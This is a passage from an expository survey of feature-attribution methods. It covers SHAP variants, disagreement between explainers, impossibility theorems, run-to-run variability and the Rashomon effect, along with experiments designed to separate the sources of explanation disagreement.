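The two versions of SHAP described earlier differ in their value function v, the rule for filling in unknown features. The interventional rule ignores correlations between features, and the conditional rule preserves them. Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits a feature only if the model uses it. Conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

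They illustrate the difference with a linear model that uses data from a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict who will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some, because it is correlated with features in the model, and gave the other features less. Crediting a feature the model doesn't use can be useful, even though it looks like a mistake. If a lender has removed a sensitive feature from a model, for example, conditional SHAP can reveal that the model still depends on it indirectly.

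Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks, one that required explaining the model and one that required explaining the world. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults at a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

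That result was guaranteed, because replacing a feature with its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is also its interventional SHAP value. No other ranking could have done better. The test still illustrates well that the interventional value measures the effect of changing one input to this model. Applicants cannot use that value to predict what would happen if they earned more, since a higher income might change their other features too.

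For the second task, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model with the absolute-value penalty described earlier, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did, because it can give credit to a gene that the lasso dropped.

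Changing the model can bring much the same improvement. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights, so it shares weight among correlated genes. Interventional SHAP on an elastic net recovered about as many of the true genes as conditional SHAP on the lasso, and on a laptop it needed seconds of fitting instead of six hours of estimation. An analyst can therefore spread credit among correlated features in either the explainer or the model, so a remedy that works at one stage does not prove that the problem arose there.

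The two versions agree when the features are independent, so this dispute, like the ambiguity in the two-feature example, arises only when features are dependent. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that combines the two versions, so users don't have to choose between them.

### Six explainers applied to the same models

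Practitioners often run several explainers on one prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features differed, came in a different order, or had different signs, as when a past bankruptcy counts towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

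Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six explainers on models trained with criminal-justice, credit, news and image data. The table shows what each explainer computes for a linear model, where w is a feature's weight and x is its value.

| Explainer | What it computes | Result for a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | slope of the output at the input | w |
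| SmoothGrad | average slope over noisy copies of the input | w |
| LIME | weights of a simple linear model fitted to outputs near the input | about w |
| Gradient × input | slope times the feature's value | wx |
| Integrated gradients | average slope on the path from a baseline, times the distance | w(x − baseline) |
| Kernel SHAP | interventional SHAP, usually by sampling | w(x − mean) |

Suppose a linear model has weights 2 and 1, the input is (0.1, 1), and the baseline is zero. The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient × input gives (0.2, 1), which ranks the second higher. Both rankings are correct, because the output is more sensitive to the first feature but the second contributes more to the output's current value.

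On the criminal-justice data (COMPAS), the results followed this division. The vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because each method then fails in its own way to find the true explanation. That may be part of the reason, but the split appeared in every model to which they applied the gradient methods. One of these was a logistic regression, where, according to the table, the methods should split even if none of them fails.

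Random error is not the main reason for these results either. COMPAS had only seven features, so Krishna and colleagues could compute Shapley values over all 128 subsets. For the other sampling-based methods, they added samples until the explanations stopped changing, or used far more than earlier work had recommended. Even so, for a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

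The units of the explanation also affected agreement. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same image segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. They mostly cited a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition is a particular problem because people who accept an explanation only when it confirms their expectations cannot use it to correct those expectations.

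The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. That figure is based on the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity to the model. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but none of the 14 described an established procedure.

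How much explainers disagree also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the training objective, so a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. This makes the explanations more consistent, but the explainers still estimate different quantities, and a user still has to know which one answers the question.

### What an attribution leaves undetermined

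A user who has settled on one explainer may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the use of attributions to infer claims about the model, such as "raising this feature would raise the score". Its proof covers every explainer with two particular properties, including interventional SHAP and, under mild conditions, integrated gradients.

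An explainer is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

A model with one feature shows how attributions with these properties can hide the effect of small changes. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone. An applicant earns 40,000 and scores 0.5. Half of the comparison group earns 20,000 and scores 0.1, and the other half earns 80,000 and scores 0.5. The group's average score is 0.3, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 for income. But two models can agree on all these scores while differing just above an income of 40,000, where the score rises in one and falls in the other. Both get the attribution 0.2,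 so the applicant cannot tell from it whether earning slightly more would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has that attribution and behaves that way. The proof assumes that the feature can vary on both sides of its current value and that some of the baseline cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model class is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition, but linear models do not because their slope is the same everywhere. For linear models, all the common methods recover the model's behaviour.

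Now let a user apply any rule that decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. The theorem concerns the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers:

rate when the score rises + rate when it falls ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1, and no rule can guarantee anything better. This limit concerns the worst model in the class, so a rule might still do well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over a class of very simple curves, and found that the attribution and the slope had different signs in at least a quarter of cases.

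Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which direction to move a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The theorem therefore describes these trained networks fairly well. Its proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

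The same theorem implies that two models can behave identically near an applicant and still have very different attributions, because completeness brings in the scores of distant cases. Some model-induced disagreement may therefore concern regions the user never asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. For example, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check whether small changes to ten pixels affect it, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

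### Rerunning the same explainer

Hwang and colleagues measured how much the same explainer's results varied between runs. SHAP averages the model's output over a background, a set of cases that supplies values for the unknown features. Using all the training data as the background is slow, so analysts commonly draw about 100 rows at random, and each new draw gives slightly different attributions.

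To compare this variation with the effect of retraining, the researchers varied two seeds, one at a time. The model seed controlled training, and the explainer seed controlled the choice of background rows. Each setting had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations for every test case. The comparison covered five kinds of models, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The main analysis always used 100 background rows.

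The table shows which source of disagreement was generally greater, and how often two explainer runs on the same FT-Transformer gave different sets of top three features when only the seed changed.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Greater source of disagreement | Top three differ between explainer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | model | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | model, with exceptions | 28% |
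| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | explainer | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | explainer | 24% |

Diabetes also had exceptions for some kinds of models. Hwang and colleagues think that retraining matters more on small datasets because limited data makes the learned model more variable. The fixed background size of 100 rows may also contribute a little. On Diabetes, that is almost a third of the training data, so two random draws overlap considerably, which reduces the sampling error by about a sixth. The overlap is negligible on the large datasets.

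Which source is greater also depends on how much computing power the analyst has. On Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of differing top-three sets from 49% to 19%. The result for large datasets therefore applies to explanations with a small background and may not hold for a larger one. But small backgrounds are common because larger ones take more computing. Even with 100 rows, a single run of one configuration on this dataset took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and each configuration needed five runs.

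The runs disagreed about the leading feature as well as those lower in the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs, and for 67.7% of borrowers, at least one of the five runs named a different leading feature from the others. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of run pairs. The applicant described at the start of this section was an extreme case, since a typical German Credit applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of five runs.

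A likely reason for the difference is that many features on Give Me Some Credit had small attributions of similar size, so a slight change could reorder them. For several kinds of models on this dataset, explanations varied more for confident predictions, with probabilities near 0 or 1, than for predictions near 0.5.

### Distances that hide changes in rank

Hwang and colleagues would have seen almost no disagreement if they had measured only the distance between attributions. They compared the Euclidean distance with a randomized baseline, which is the distance between two explanations that each divide a fixed total of 0.4 among the features at random. With 100 background rows, the share of run pairs that exceeded this baseline rounded to 0% on every dataset.

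The baseline partly explains this. The paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds differed from those that used all the training data by 0.006 to 0.010 on average. The threshold is more than ten times as large, so almost any change on that dataset would fall below it, including one that replaced the leading feature.

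The baseline for rankings is different and assumes that two rankings come from a common order with some random swaps. It errs in the other direction, because it is very easy to exceed. Replacing a single feature in the top three gives a distance of 0.5, while the threshold for German Credit is 0.298, so exceeding the baseline means only that at least one of the top three features was replaced. The 42.9% for the leading feature is easier to interpret because it does not rely on either baseline.

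Whether the small distances or the changed rankings matter depends on what the user reads. Someone who uses the scores to reconstruct the prediction loses little, but a borrower who is told only the main reason for a refusal may get a different reason if the bank reruns the program.

### Stable answers to a different question

One remedy is to choose the background more carefully. The compress then explain method selects rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of run pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, so most of the disagreement remained.

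K-Means backgrounds were much more stable. K-Means groups similar cases into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a background row. Different runs find similar centres, so their explanations are similar too. But the centres are not a random sample of the data. With 100 centres for 36,000 training cases, each stands for 360 people on average and may have a combination of values that no real person has.

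This changes the value function. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of people with debts of 20 and 80, and a decision tree outputs 1 if debt is above 60 and 0 otherwise. The average output for these people is 0.5. The centre has a debt of 50, for which the output is 0. If every run finds the same centre, every run will give exactly the same answer, but it will not be the average over the people in the data. (For a linear model the two would match, apart from rounding.)

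Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with a reference that used the whole training set as background. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows, and 16% with compress then explain. The K-Means explanations are not necessarily wrong, since they estimate a different quantity. But an analyst who wanted the average over real borrowers and judged methods by their stability would have picked K-Means, the method furthest from that average. The trees give the cleanest comparison because some neural-network references came from separate runs with slightly different model outputs.

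The study also cannot fully separate the sources of disagreement. SHAP can sample subsets of known features as well as background rows, but the seed for sampling subsets had no effect in the version of Kernel SHAP that needed it. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute all explainer-induced disagreement to the background. This limit should matter most for German Credit, where Kernel SHAP used 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features. For the other three datasets, it covered all the subsets. The researchers did not pair every model seed with every explainer seed, so the study cannot show whether some trained models are harder to explain consistently than others.

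### When agreement is worth having

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that whether explanations should agree depends on what they are meant to explain: how a model responds near one input, how it works overall, how to obtain a different outcome, or how it captures real patterns in the world. It is unsurprising that different models have different explanations if the user wants to know only how a particular model works, but the difference is a reason for concern if the user wants to learn about the world.

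Hancox-Li draws on a long tradition in the philosophy of science, which holds that a result is more likely to be real if several partly independent methods lead to it. If two independent methods are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong only 4% of the time. Also, if a result still holds when some assumptions change, it cannot depend on those assumptions. Explanations that vary from one good model to the next lack this support, even if each describes its own model perfectly.

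The argument is weaker if the methods share their errors. Equally good models usually learn from the same data, so a faulty measurement can cause the same error in all of them. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. Hancox-Li acknowledges that the independence of such models needs further study. He also counts agreement between different explainers as evidence, which makes sense only if they should give the same answer. The gradient and gradient × input, for example, can both describe a real pattern correctly and still rank the features differently.

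Hancox-Li adds an ethical reason to care about agreement. People who are refused credit tend to hear an explanation as a justification, and may not know that an equally accurate model would have produced a different one. An organisation that knows this can choose the model whose explanation sounds best, such as one in which race appears unimportant. Hancox-Li accepts that experts may not need to hear about every rejected model, but he considers it misleading to give lay people a single explanation as if there were no others.

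His distinction helps sort these disagreements. Random error is a fault for every purpose, because if two runs estimate the same property of one model and get different results, at least one is inexact. Disagreement between methods that estimate different quantities is harmless once the user knows which quantity each method estimates. Differences between models can be harmless to someone inspecting one model but serious for someone studying the world.

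### Differences that exact computation leaves

If an analyst chooses one estimand and computes it without error, the explainer always gives the same answer for the same model, but it may still give different answers for different models. On the Diabetes dataset, using all the training data as background reduced disagreement between explainer runs to a rate that rounded to zero. But retraining was generally the greater source of disagreement on that dataset even with a background of 100 rows, and a larger background does not make the retrained models more alike.

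The two-feature example involved no sampling, yet each version of SHAP ranked the features in opposite orders for two almost equally accurate models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a general version of this in a few lines. If two equally good models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to each model must change with the model, so it cannot be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof does not depend on sampling error, so a better explainer cannot remove the conflict.

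## Evidence that would tell the sources apart

The proof in *The Attribution Impossibility* starts from two equally good models that rank features in opposite orders. It does not establish whether the models count as equally good because of the problem or because of the modelling. Experiments can help settle this only where the rival views predict different results.

### Three groups of causes

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three groups, largely by how they respond to more data.

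| Group | Causes | As the sample grows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | small samples, noisy outcomes | multiplicity shrinks and finally vanishes |
| Structural | several minima in the loss, unmeasured variables | multiplicity persists |
| Procedural | training that misses the best model, restricted model classes | depends on the analyst's choices |

The statistical group rests on a standard result. With n examples, the gap between a model's measured loss and its true loss is at most of the order of √(d/n), where d measures the flexibility of the model class, so four times as much data halves the bound. If the true losses of two models differ by less than this bound, the sample may be too small to show which is better.

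However, Parikh defines the Rashomon set with a tolerance that does not depend on the sample size. In the two-feature example, a set with a fixed tolerance stayed as wide as the data grew. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves that at a fixed tolerance, the set estimated from a sample approaches the set for the whole population, and the population's set can contain many models. Statistical multiplicity therefore disappears only if the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows.

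The structural group includes non-convexity, even though it depends on how the analyst writes the model. A loss is *convex* in a model's weights if it is bowl-shaped, so that any low point is the lowest. Parikh counts non-convexity as structural because more data does not remove the extra minima. Suppose the outcome is x plus noise, and x has mean 0 and variance 1. For the model f(x) = wx, the excess loss is (w − 1)², which has one minimum. If the analyst writes the same model as f(x) = uvx, the excess loss becomes (uv − 1)², which is not convex and has a minimum wherever uv = 1, for example at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). The analyst created these extra minima by splitting one weight in two, and no amount of data will remove them.

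All of these minima represent the same function, as networks with reordered units do, so SHAP gives them the same explanation. Other minima represent different functions, and their explanations can differ, but these minima also depend on the model class. Parikh cites a proof that in sufficiently large networks every local minimum is a global minimum and all of them are connected, so even network size affects this "structural" cause.

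An unmeasured variable, by contrast, is missing whichever model the analyst chooses. Disagreement that persists with unlimited data cannot come from sampling error, but it may still come from the modelling. For example, the earlier gradient-descent runs stopped too soon and ranked two correlated features in opposite orders, even though they used the expected loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

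### Is the question badly posed?

Parikh concedes that the problem and the algorithm jointly shape the models people obtain, so it is hard to attribute the ambiguity to either one. A fourth position goes further and rejects the choice between "inherent" and "artifact", holding that the problem allows several explanations and the choice of model picks one. The explanations of two trained models can differ only if the problem allows more than one and something leads the two training runs to different ones.

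*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adopts a definition of the Rashomon effect that combines a difference of perspective with equally plausible accounts, where no evidence favours one account over the others. The paper attributes the effect to information lost in learning, partly because the data distribution is complex and partly because approximation has limits.

A small calculation shows why it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Suppose two rankings are equally compatible with the data, and a training procedure arrives at the first with probability p. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

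2p(1 − p)

Suppose the data support two rankings equally well, and each training run independently produces the first with probability p. Two runs then disagree half of the time if p is 0.5, 9.5% of the time if p is 0.95, and never if p is 1. If the data supported only one ranking and every run produced a ranking the data supported, the runs would agree however random the training was.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) retrained language models on the same data with different random seeds to find out what determines how much their explanations change. The task had a strong effect, the classes to be learned had a smaller one, and the sentence context had the smallest.

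*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports experiments on image models in which the researchers controlled a property of the training data. Some values of this property made an "aligned" pattern of explanation more likely, and others favoured an "inverted" pattern. However, in one configuration that favoured the aligned pattern, one of three seeds led to the inverted one, and the reverse happened in another configuration. Three seeds per configuration are too few to give reliable frequencies, but the results show that the data can change the odds of each pattern while the seed determines which one appears in a given run.

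The fourth position is right that many disagreements arise only when the problem is permissive and the procedure varies. The original question is still worth asking because we can identify which change would remove the disagreement. Longer training would have been enough for the gradient-descent runs. When two features are identical, longer training doesn't help, and the analyst has to measure something new or adopt a rule for dividing the credit between them.

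### What "inherent" has to specify

Allowing only one model or fixing the random seed makes explanations agree, but the choice is arbitrary, because a different model or seed would have produced another explanation with the same support. Since a model class can be restricted to a single model, no ambiguity is inherent across every conceivable model class. Conversely, a class that allows arbitrary ripples in the fitted function makes the explanation of almost any problem ambiguous at any positive tolerance. A claim that ambiguity is inherent therefore needs a stated range of model classes, tolerances and explainers.

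In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.95, either a smaller tolerance or a smaller model class was enough to make the ranking unambiguous. If the features are identical, neither change does so under interventional SHAP. But conditional SHAP gives identical features equal credit in every model, so even complete redundancy makes explanations ambiguous only for some explainers.

Results on real datasets are just as sensitive to the width of the set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by how much their removal harms the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. On the "bank" dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, while the ranking from 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64. On "banknote", the figures were 0.68 and 0.93. A researcher who looked only at the best tree would have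 been badly misled about the wider set on "bank", and much less so on "banknote".

Studies should also state how they measure performance. As *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) points out, a researcher may train models with log loss but judge them by accuracy. Models with different losses can all be 100% accurate, and so count as equally good.

Hwang and colleagues already define multiplicity across repeated runs in relative terms, with a stated dataset, task, model class, explainer, measure and threshold. For the claim that ambiguity is inherent, four conditions seem reasonable:

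- The claim names a question, such as which of two features ranks first, and a range of model classes, tolerances and explainers.
- For every combination in that range, the Rashomon set for the whole population contains at least two functions whose explanations answer the question differently.
- Every class in the range contains models close to the lowest achievable loss, and it treats the competing features alike. If it allows a model that relies on x₁, it also allows the corresponding model that relies on x₂.
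- The classes exclude functions that the analyst has independent reasons to reject, such as the rippled model in a problem known to be smooth.

The third condition rules out agreement that the analyst simply imposes, and ambiguity that arises only because the model class is too small, as when an analyst allows one feature although the outcome depends equally on two. The second condition refers to the whole population, so ambiguity caused by sampling error cannot satisfy it. Nobody can check the second condition directly for a real problem, so researchers need indirect tests.

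### Six tests and their predictions

The table sets out what each view predicts in its simplest form. An actual problem may have several causes at once.

| Test | If the problem is the cause | If model building is the cause | If the explainer is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data and shrink the tolerance | disagreement levels off above zero | disagreement levels off unless training also improves | disagreement continues on a single fixed model |
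| Reduce noise in the outcome | explanations agree more, if noise was the reason | little change | little change |
| Break the redundancy between features | explanations agree more | little change | methods that treat correlation differently agree more, but random error remains |
| Train several model classes on identical inputs | the same features are interchangeable in every suitable class | instability depends on the class | disagreement also appears within each model |
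| Control the seeds separately | better training does not make runs agree | better training makes runs agree while seeds still vary | the explainer's seed matters with the model fixed |
| Generate data by a known process | disagreement appears when researchers build in redundancy | disagreement appears without redundancy | explanations of the true function also disagree |

No single row is enough to tell the sources apart. In the first row, the problem and the modelling lead to the same plateau, so adding data can identify sampling error, but explaining the ambiguity that remains requires another test.

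### More data

In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations converge as the sample grows. For each of five datasets, they compared up to 17 kinds of models and kept the best three. They trained these models on subsets that began at 16 cases and roughly doubled in size up to the full training set. At each size, they retuned the models, trained them on ten overlapping parts of the data, and used SHAP to explain predictions on a separate test set.

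They measured agreement between explanations from the same kind of model trained on different parts of the data. They also measured each model's agreement with a "consensus", the average of the three models' absolute SHAP values at the largest sample size. The last two columns give the rank correlation between sample size and each kind of agreement. A high value means that agreement rose steadily with more data, not that agreement was high.

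| Dataset | Cases | Models kept | Same model, different data | Each model and the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | three kinds of boosted trees | 0.889 | 0.766 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | naive Bayes, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.412 | 0.875 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gaussian process, extra trees, naive Bayes | 0.080 | 0.334 |
| Diabetes | 768 | support vector machine, extra trees, Gaussian process | 0.458 | 0.862 |
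| Student | 100 | two kinds of boosted trees, decision tree | 0.298 | −0.096 |

Agreement with the consensus rose significantly with sample size on COMPAS, Framingham and Diabetes. For models of the same kind, only the COMPAS correlation remained significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple tests. Explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 cases. Poiret and colleagues conclude that larger samples reduce the Rashomon effect and lead towards a single, coherent explanation.

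The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because each model contributes a third of the consensus it is compared with. Suppose three models converge on explanations that each assign all the importance to a different feature. Each model would still move closer to the average as its own explanation stabilized. On an ordinary cosine scale, where 1 means identical proportions, each model's similarity to the consensus would reach 0.58, even though no two explanations had anything in common. A better test would compare the models with one another at every sample size and estimate where their agreement levels off.

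Agreement did not rise significantly on two datasets, Student and German Credit. On Student, the models agreed closely even with little data, so agreement had hardly any room to rise. On German Credit, the models predicted no better than guesswork, yet their agreement was high in the smallest samples, fell, and then rose again. Agreement is therefore not a sign that models have learned anything, and a test with more data should also report accuracy.

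Poiret and colleagues did not test neural networks, where the starting weights have a strong effect. More recent work covers only parts of the question. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) separates the error in feature importance into the spread among models trained on different samples of the same size and the distance between their average and the average from large samples of 200 cases. With samples of 30 cases, the spread was already small for the important features. This separation would have helped the earlier study, because models can agree closely on an average that still changes as the sample grows. But all the models were logistic regressions, so the result is weak evidence about disagreement that comes from the model class or the seed.

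*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) counts the different patterns of predictions among good decision trees as the number of labelled examples grows. On Iris, a small dataset of flowers, the count started between about 7 and 22,000, depending on the tolerance, and fell to one. The method chooses to label examples on which good trees disagree, so it should reduce the count faster than random sampling.

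*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that at a fixed tolerance, the size of the Rashomon set grows exponentially with the number of records. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two count different things. The theorem counts ways to change the decisions on individual records. If models may differ from the best one on up to 5% of records, and every such pattern is possible, there are about 79 million patterns for 100 records and more than 20 quadrillion for 200. Sparse trees can produce only a tiny fraction of these patterns, so a few new labels can rule out most of the ones they produce. We therefore cannot tell from a count of models whether explanations are converging, unless the model class and the unit of counting stay the same.

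### Changing the problem

Researchers can change the noise in the outcome without changing the features. The simplest way is to measure the outcome several times and use the average. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.95, the ranking is open at a 5% tolerance when the noise variance is 1. If all the noise is measurement error, averaging three independent measurements of each outcome cuts the noise variance to a third. The 5% tolerance then falls from 0.05 to 0.017, which is below the threshold of 0.025, so the ranking is settled.

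As with the noise mechanism described earlier, this works because the tolerance is a percentage of the loss, so the test should also report results at a fixed absolute tolerance. The analyst must also keep the model class the same, since cleaner data might tempt them to use a more complex one. If explanations remain just as varied under both tolerances, noise is probably not what keeps the rival models in the set.

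Changing the features tests redundancy more directly. An analyst can remove one of two features that seem interchangeable, as in the five-frame experiment suggested for the driving study, or add a measurement that distinguishes them. Spieker and colleagues propose leaving out objects that their models identified as relevant. If redundancy caused the disagreement, removing one feature should leave the loss unchanged and make the remaining explanations more alike.

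An experiment can sometimes reduce the redundancy between x₁ and x₂ without removing anything. Suppose researchers set them independently in a share q of the cases, keeping each feature's variance at 1. The correlation in the combined data then falls from 0.95 to 0.95(1 − q). At a 5% tolerance, the ranking is settled once the correlation is below 0.9, which requires q to exceed about 5.3%. With 10,000 cases, randomising 530 would be enough, provided that x₁ causes the outcome and continues to affect it in the same way.

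Exact redundancy can be even easier to break. In the earlier example with two Markov boundaries, one model used only A and the other only B. Both made the same prediction in every case that could occur, so no amount of the original data could tell them apart. An experiment could create the missing case in which A is 0 and B is 1. The first model would give the outcome a probability of 0.8, and the second would give it 0.3. If one of them is right, ten such cases would identify it about 95% of the time.

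Experiments of this kind change the joint distribution and so create a new prediction problem. This change makes them useful because it reveals which feature of the old problem made the explanation ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the old data contained the answer.

Synthetic data gives researchers the most control. They can add a redundant feature, change the noise or hide a variable, and they know the best possible predictor in each case. They can also run the explainer directly on that predictor. If the explanation changes from run to run, the cause is the explainer rather than training. Gross and colleagues used an environment that offers similar control over behaviour, and verified there that different networks always act the same way. But synthetic data shows only what can cause disagreement. To argue that the same cause operates in hospital records or traffic scenes, researchers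 have to find its other effects there too.

### Changing the models

A fair comparison of model classes requires identical inputs, which the driving study did not use. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tested four kinds of tree models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It used only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairs.

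The mean rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Another experiment included neural networks.

| | Linear | Tree | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Tree | 0.525 | 0.717 | 0.509 |
| Neural | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.552 |

The model class clearly matters, at least for trees and linear models. Explanations for neural networks matched one another only slightly more than they matched those for other classes. On the Adult income dataset, explanations for XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) mostly highlighted marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression highlighted education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag logistic regression but not XGBoost, although both made the same prediction.

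Thackshanaramana B goes further and argues that the model class is *the* source of the disagreement, because the training seed had no effect. XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds produced rankings with a correlation of exactly 1.000. This is probably because XGBoost's default settings use every example and every feature to build each tree, which leaves the seed almost nothing to change. The disagreement among neural networks in the same paper shows that training randomness can matter a great deal when the procedure includes it.

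The explainer may also contribute to the gap. The study used a version of SHAP designed for trees on the tree models and a sampling version on logistic regression, and the two may fill in unknown features differently. With LIME on all the models, the difference between the two kinds of pairs fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. That is plausible, but testing every model with the same version of SHAP would settle it.

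The paper also offers a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if the outcome depends on an interaction between features. In that case, however, flexible trees can learn the interaction and a linear model cannot, so the linear model has a higher loss under squared error or log loss, and with enough data the analyst would know this. The gap persists among *equally good* models only if the tolerance is wide enough to include the linear one. In the main experiment, logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree models, so a tolerance of two percentage points would have excluded it on average.

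The prediction problem also mattered. On a text dataset with 856 features, more than 60% of pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5, compared with fewer than 20% on a banknote dataset with four features. The model classes were the same for both datasets, so they alone cannot explain the difference.

Fixing the random seed always removes the variation that the seed caused, whether the ambiguity is inherent or an artifact, so fixing it can't tell us which is true. A more useful test is to vary the seed and improve the training, for example by training for longer. If the explanations then agree and the loss is no worse, the original disagreement was an artifact of training.

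Varying the training seed and the explainer seed separately helps distinguish the model's effect from the explainer's. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes an experiment on models of students in online courses. For 100 students in each course, the researchers compared explanations across five training seeds, and then across five explainer seeds with one model. Changing the training seed changed feature importance a lot, while changing the explainer seed changed it only a little. Hwang and colleagues found the reverse on their larger datasets, but they used SHAP with a small background, whereas the education study used counterfactual explanations. Neither result shows which seed matters more in general. Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness within training, but they kept the split between training and test data fixed,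 so they did not vary the sample.

### A crossed experiment

A *crossed* experiment varies several sources together, so that researchers can compare their effects on one scale. Suppose they draw 20 samples of 1,000 cases and train three model classes on each, with ten seeds per class, for a total of 600 models. They run the explainer five times on every model, which produces 3,000 explanations. For one applicant, they record the importance score of income and divide its variance among the sample, the model class, the seed, and the explainer run.

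The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the sources contribute separately and that only the sampling part shrinks as the sample size n grows, in proportion to 1/n.

| Source | Variance at n = 1,000 | Variance at n = 100,000 | Share at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.7% |
| Model class | 0.25 | 0.25 | 41.4% |
| Training seed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 41.4% |
| Explainer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 16.6% |
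| Total | 1.00 | 0.604 | 100% |

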